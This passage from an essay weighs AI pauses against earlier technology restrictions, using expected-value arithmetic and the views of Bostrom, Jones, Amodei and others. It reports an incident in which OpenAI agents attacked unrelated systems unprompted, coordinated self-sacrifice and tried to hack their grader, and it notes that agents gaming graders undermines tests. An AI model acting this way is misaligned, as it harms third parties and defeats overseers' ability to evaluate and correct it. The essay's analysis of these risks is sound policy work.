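A full estimate would also subtract the harm the restriction prevented. If limiting Mythos for two months gave hospitals and their suppliers time to fix software that criminals would otherwise have attacked, it may have saved some patients too.

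## Does AI risk resemble these cases?

The measured costs of AI caution are small so far, but they come from short and partial restrictions. The larger argument is about diseases that future AI might cure and disasters it might cause. One rule covers AI and the older technologies alike. A restriction pays when

probability of disaster × share of that risk it removes × loss in the disaster > cost of the restriction.

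For Germany's reactors, the rule gave a break-even probability of one in three, far above any realistic chance of a major accident. For Kenya's ban on GM food, the probability of harm was so low that almost no cost was justified. AI is harder to judge because people disagree enormously about the probability of harm, and because both the loss from that harm and the cost of precaution could be vast.

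### What a year's delay would have to achieve

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose an AI system could prevent all of those deaths from the day of its release, but might instead kill everyone. A one-year delay would cost 60 million lives, so it would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points.

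The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, AI prevents every death | 0.73 |
| AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| The delay lasts one month | 0.06 |
| Life-years count instead of lives: 15 lost per death during the delay, 40 per person in an extinction | 0.27 |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 0.06 |
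| The delay lasts 50 years | 37 |

Whether a delay can achieve this depends on how large the initial risk is. If the AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a one-year delay has to remove about 7% of that risk. If the chance is 1%, the delay has to remove almost three quarters of it. Below 0.73%, no one-year delay can save more lives of people alive today than it loses, however well people use the time. A delay could also raise the risk, for instance by letting a careless developer overtake a careful one, and then it would lose more lives than it saved under any of these assumptions.

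Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk is not fixed, because it depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. That is a good reason to pay as much attention to the second factor in the rule, the share of the risk that a restriction removes, as to the first.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about this trade-off for more than twenty years and has reached very different results depending on whose lives he counts. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity could spread through space, every year of delay would waste a huge number of potential lives, but extinction would lose all of them. If that future lasted a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about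 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Refusing the operation is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if

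(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The limit depends mostly on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, and few people want superintelligence never to be launched. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually.

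When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is usually zero if the risk is low and less than ten years if it is higher. Much longer waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if research makes AI safer very quickly, and achieves little if research makes almost no difference. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, because researchers will learn most once they can study the real system.

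His model probably overestimates the harm from short delays. He assumes that one person in 40 (2.5%) dies each year, to get an average of 40 remaining years of life. The actual rate is 0.73%, because most people alive today are far from old age. A one-year delay would therefore lead to less than a third as many deaths as in his model, although the gap would narrow over a delay of several decades as today's population aged.

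Bostrom also finds that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that he has left out future generations and other factors that matter to an overall judgement. The two works are therefore consistent, but policymakers can't use both until someone decides how much weight to give future generations.

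### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. Suppose an AI brings growth of 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year it runs. People should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because up to that point the extra income outweighs the risk.

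Suppose that ratio is six today, and that each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. The ratio then rises by 0.1 a year, so people should run the AI for

(10 − 6) ÷ 0.1 = 40 years.

By then incomes would have grown about 50-fold, and the risk would have added up to one in three. The Digital Speaker's *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress* reports the same result. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about wellbeing. If each doubling of income adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the same calculation gives four and a half years and a total risk of about 4%. Under that assumption, people who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives to become richer.

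As Bostrom notes, far more risk is acceptable in Jones's model if AI also lowers death rates. But Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, accounts for growth that would happen without AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people who wait still get richer.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of the scenarios considered, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. That would be about $300 billion a year for the United States. By comparison, during the Covid-19 pandemic the country in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's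 GDP per head. Funding safety research also has an advantage over a pause, because it doesn't make patients wait for new treatments.

### What people could learn by waiting

Waiting is worth more if it teaches people something before they make a decision they can't reverse. Economists call this option value, and it is the reason India could sensibly postpone a decision in the Golden Rice model. For AI, suppose a new system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of extinction, and nobody knows which. Launching it now means an expected loss of

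0.5 × 0.1 × 8.2 billion = 410 million lives.

Now suppose a year of tests would reveal the answer, and five more years of work would make a dangerous system safe. At 60 million deaths a year, the expected loss from waiting is

60 million + 0.5 × 300 million = 210 million lives,

so waiting is much better. But if the tests reveal nothing and the developer launches anyway, the loss is 470 million, and the pause has only made things worse. Irreversible losses also occur on both sides, because nobody can bring back the people who die during the wait.

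The best plan is therefore rarely to delay for a fixed period. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch soon if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He warns that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If the possible loss is large enough, the decision rule can seem to justify anything. Suppose somebody claims that a new kind of spreadsheet has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10³⁰ future lives. The expected loss is a billion billion lives, so the rule seems to favor banning the spreadsheet. But somebody else could claim that the ban has the same chance of causing the same loss. Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies here, because a rule that both requires and forbids the ban gives no guidance.

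This is a serious problem for anyone who combines the numbers in "Astronomical Waste" with a very small probability, but it is a much weaker objection to the usual arguments about AI. Jones counts only present lives, and so does the 0.73-point example, in which a risk below that level can't justify even a year's delay. Many people who worry about AI also think the risk is far from tiny. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10% within ten years.

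However, such estimates are personal judgements. Reactor engineers have a few meltdowns to count, but AI has never caused human extinction, so neither Hubinger nor a critic who puts the chance at 0.01% can refute the other with data.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

The most prominent recent call for restraint came from the CEO of Anthropic, a company that builds frontier AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He published the essay on 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

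Amodei thinks delaying AI has a downside. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He changed his mind about speed for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since around the summer of 2026 because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which showed him what a group of misaligned AI agents might do.

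He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This argument from option value resembles Bostrom's advice to pause once there is a real system to examine.

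His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow straight away. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

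Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example, a two-year delay led to 120 million deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If Hubinger's 10% is right, that is 15% of the risk. The delay Amodei wants would lead to fewer deaths, because he wants to slow progress, not halt it. But he doesn't estimate how much risk a year of research removes, and his case depends most on that number.

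In his November essay, Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, describes what Anthropic is doing in the meantime. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) also reports the delay, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

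### The size of the harm

Even the highest estimate for Chernobyl, 60,000 deaths, is less than a hundred-thousandth of humanity. A country that regrets building reactors can shut them down, and one that regrets planting a GM crop can stop, although some of the altered genes may already have spread. Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI in this respect, because people feared a germ that could multiply by itself, cross borders and never be recalled. They were wrong about the danger, but for a time they faced a decision similar to the one about AI.

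Extinction is worse than any of these because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. AI's benefits could also be larger. According to notes from a 2023 talk by Jones (Markus Academy, 2025), AI is fundamentally different from nuclear technology because it combines a risk of extinction with "incredible potential benefits". In an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, Jones says AI could be more important than electricity or the internet, but also more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

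Some AI disasters would be less extreme. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The upper estimate for Fukushima, $750 billion, is in the same range. Society would recover from such an attack, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works about as well for it as for reactors.

The larger a feared harm is, the weaker the evidence can be and still justify a precaution, although the size of the harm is not evidence that the fear is correct. A 1% risk of losing some export sales may not justify a moratorium, but a 1% risk of extinction could justify extensive precautions.

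### Evidence from accidents and tests

In the Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group would succeed, and they tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

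Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal. Still, the incident is better evidence of a hazard than scientists had in 1974, when no one had seen recombinant bacteria harm anything. The nearest parallel may be Three Mile Island, where a dangerous process got out of control but did little damage. In both cases, people disagree about how much we can infer from the event about a much worse one. Amodei fears that agents with the same flaws and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. That would require abilities to grow faster than safeguards, which seems possible, but we can't conclude it from the incident alone.

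There is also disagreement about recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take it seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This result counts against the idea that AI could already take over the whole research process. It doesn't contradict Amodei, because AI could still speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments.

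An easy and decisive test would settle more than any of these arguments. The polyoma tests helped settle the question for recombinant DNA, because putting altered bacteria into mice came close to the event that people feared. Testing AI is easy in one sense, since a developer can run a model through thousands of simulated situations in a day. But nobody can safely test whether a system would take over the world by giving it the chance. And when agents try to hack their grader, a good score may mean that they behaved well or that the hacking worked, a problem that did not arise with bacteria.

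Passing a few tests also proves less than one might hope. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. The chance of passing five in a row is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%,

compared with 59% for a system with a 10% risk. Five passes therefore barely help to distinguish the two. A system with a 95% risk would pass all five about once in three million attempts, so tests like these are good at catching only the most dangerous systems. Better tests might do more, and a delay that produced them could be worth more than one spent repeating the old ones.

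### What fills the gap

When Germany closed its reactors, coal replaced much of their output. Similarly, if one AI company stops, another company's model is likely to replace its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by a single lab would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing.

This kind of displacement limits the cost of a pause, but it may also cancel the benefit. Suppose a careful developer's system would have a 5% chance of causing extinction and a careless rival's 10%, and each is equally likely to finish first. If a pause by the careful developer raises the rival's chance of winning to 70%, the overall risk goes up by

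0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point.

These invented numbers show how a well-meant precaution could do more harm than the 0.73 points that would justify a year's delay. The result would change if the rival copied the pause, or if the careful developer used the time to find safeguards that both could adopt. Amodei argues that such copying is common in AI because companies compete for staff who care about safety.

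A restriction on every developer avoids this problem, but it would leave patients with only existing AI models and human doctors, and with the diseases that neither can cure. Something similar happened with Golden Rice, where the supplements used in its place reached only some of the children. The benefits and harms of an AI restriction therefore tend to grow together as it covers more of the industry. Competition between countries makes full coverage difficult, although Amodei, in his November essay, welcomes a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other.

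### How long restrictions last

How much harm a mistaken restriction does depends on how quickly people correct it. The recombinant DNA rules loosened within a few years, while South Australia kept its canola moratorium until 2020 and American reactors spent decades under rules that the government is only now revising. The politics of nuclear power have changed. A House committee unanimously approved six bills on nuclear licensing in September 2026, according to Finan (2026) in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, but their success will depend on how well officials carry them out. In *New, Cheaper Electricity Needs Permitting Reform*, Budinger, Bauman and Rothrock (2026), who favour nuclear power, say the NRC is trying to update a "vague and archaic rule". They expect America to need many hundreds of gigawatts of new generating capacity in the next 20 years. Demand for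 electricity may be doing as much as new evidence about radiation to loosen the rules.

The AI pauses of 2026 ended within weeks or months because the companies had imposed them on themselves. Competition gives a company a strong reason to resume work, so critics have less cause to worry that a voluntary pause will last for decades. But competition could also end a pause before anyone has fixed the problem that prompted it.

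A law could last much longer. If a temporary halt turned into a 50-year one, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 37 percentage points to break even in the earlier example. Only people who think disaster is quite likely could accept such a long halt. The recombinant DNA rules were easier to loosen partly because they were agency guidelines rather than a statute. An AI law that expired unless legislators renewed it would offer similar protection, though they could still renew a bad law.

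### Who raises the alarm, and who profits

Campaign groups led the opposition to nuclear power and GM crops, while the warning about recombinant DNA came from scientists who worked on it. AI is more like recombinant DNA in this respect. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Trent. In Mazur's sample of old controversies, valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised institutions than from campaigners. This supports listening to AI researchers, but the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 were insiders too, and the danger they feared was close to nonexistent.

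The biologists also had little to gain from their own moratorium, and many had to give up experiments. An AI company, however, might benefit from strict rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. Trent calls the word "frontier" a moat, meaning a barrier that protects an established business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public.

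Karpf's best example is the plan to place evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but the government requires banks to have supervisors. An evaluator who earns a fraction of what the company's engineers earn may also soon apply to join them. Both problems are good reasons to make outside evaluation compulsory and fund it independently rather than abandon it.

Investors don't seem to have expected Anthropic's November measures to hurt it much. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, according to Parekh. This fits the suspicion that caution is good for Anthropic's business, but it could also mean that a six-week delay is too short to matter.

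The history of nuclear power suggests that commercial interests can turn public fear into policy, as fossil-fuel companies and mining unions seem to have done after Chernobyl. In AI, there are financial interests on both sides. Investors such as Andreessen would lose from strict rules, and leading developers might gain from some of them. Anthropic's motives don't affect whether AI is dangerous, just as coal companies' motives didn't affect whether reactors were safe. But such motives are a reason to check who would pay for a rule and who could avoid it. Many of Amodei's critics also want more precaution than he does. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

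### Do accidents bring the harshest rules?

Nuclear power also offers a lesson almost opposite to Andreessen's. American regulators added hundreds of requirements after Three Mile Island, and Germany shut eight reactors within days of Fukushima. If accidents bring the harshest rules, an industry that takes care early may avoid much heavier restrictions later.

A safety measure can be worth its cost to the AI industry if it makes a major accident less likely. Suppose a measure costs the industry 2% of its output for ten years, and a major accident would lead to rules that halved its output for the same period. The measure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an accident by at least four percentage points. This calculation leaves out any harm to the public, which would strengthen the case for the measure.

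But the older cases give only partial support. American reactor costs were rising steeply before Three Mile Island, and GM crops faced moratoria in Europe and Australia although they had caused no disaster. So a good safety record does not guarantee lenient treatment. Early care can also attract political pressure. The recombinant DNA scientists' warning did so, although their openness may have helped prevent harsher laws.

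Being careful may not protect a company or country from the reaction to an accident elsewhere, either. After the Chernobyl accident, reactor construction slowed even in democracies whose reactors had containment buildings, which Chernobyl's lacked. Thalidomide did most of its damage in Europe, but the US Congress still tightened the rules for every new drug. Three Mile Island should also worry AI companies, because it frightened people without doing them any detectable harm. To protect their industry, AI developers everywhere would have to prevent alarming failures as well as harmful ones.

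This makes the lesson a better argument for common standards than for voluntary care by the most responsible firms. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei had already proposed that governments regulate frontier AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical testing. Aviation is a counterexample to nuclear power. Regulators wrote many of its rules after fatal crashes, and air travel still became very safe and very common. Strict rules did not ruin the industry, perhaps because aircraft makers could build the same certified design thousands of times, while American utilities often built each reactor almost from scratch.

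### Is AI a normal technology?

People who disagree about the comparison often agree about nuclear power. Andreessen thinks fear of reactors was a catastrophic mistake and slowing AI would repeat it. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes a calmer argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and governments should usually deal with harms as they appear, using tools such as liability law. He has since applied the same approach to AI.

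In favor of this position, the people who lose from a delay usually go unnoticed, and the rules on nuclear power show how long a costly precaution can last. Thierer's approach also works well for harms that a society can survive and learn from, which include nearly everything in the history of nuclear power and GM crops. It works badly if society might not survive the first serious failure. Someone who accepts it for AI therefore has to believe that extinction is extremely unlikely, or that smaller disasters would come first and leave time to respond.

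Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with much of the critics' history. Like many other advocates of AI safety, he supports nuclear power and GM crops and opposes much of the regulation that holds back new technology. He makes an exception for frontier AI because a system more capable than humans could pursue its own aims and resist correction, which reactors and crops cannot do. His support for the older technologies makes him harder to dismiss as someone who fears everything new, though it doesn't prove him right about frontier AI. He also thinks Amodei is too optimistic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

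In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. If they are right, the older cases are a fairly good guide, and AI policy mostly means balancing ordinary harms against ordinary benefits.

That doesn't mean they agree with Andreessen. In their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of the second mistake, because the cars are safer than human drivers. California's freeway ban is a weaker example than most, since the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. But Kapoor and colleagues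 also say that slowing change can provide valuable time. They want society to become resilient enough to withstand misuse and accidents even when capable AI models are widely available. Better-protected computer networks, for instance, would limit the damage from a swarm of agents whether or not anyone had slowed the agents' development.

The bottlenecks they emphasize affect both sides of the decision rule. If institutions change slowly, AI will take longer to do great good and perhaps longer to do great harm. How much a pause delays the benefits depends on the kind of bottleneck. If clinical trials take eight years, a one-year delay in discovering a drug still makes patients wait an extra year for it. But if AI has already proposed more drugs than hospitals can test, a one-year pause in training the next model would delay those patients' treatment very little.
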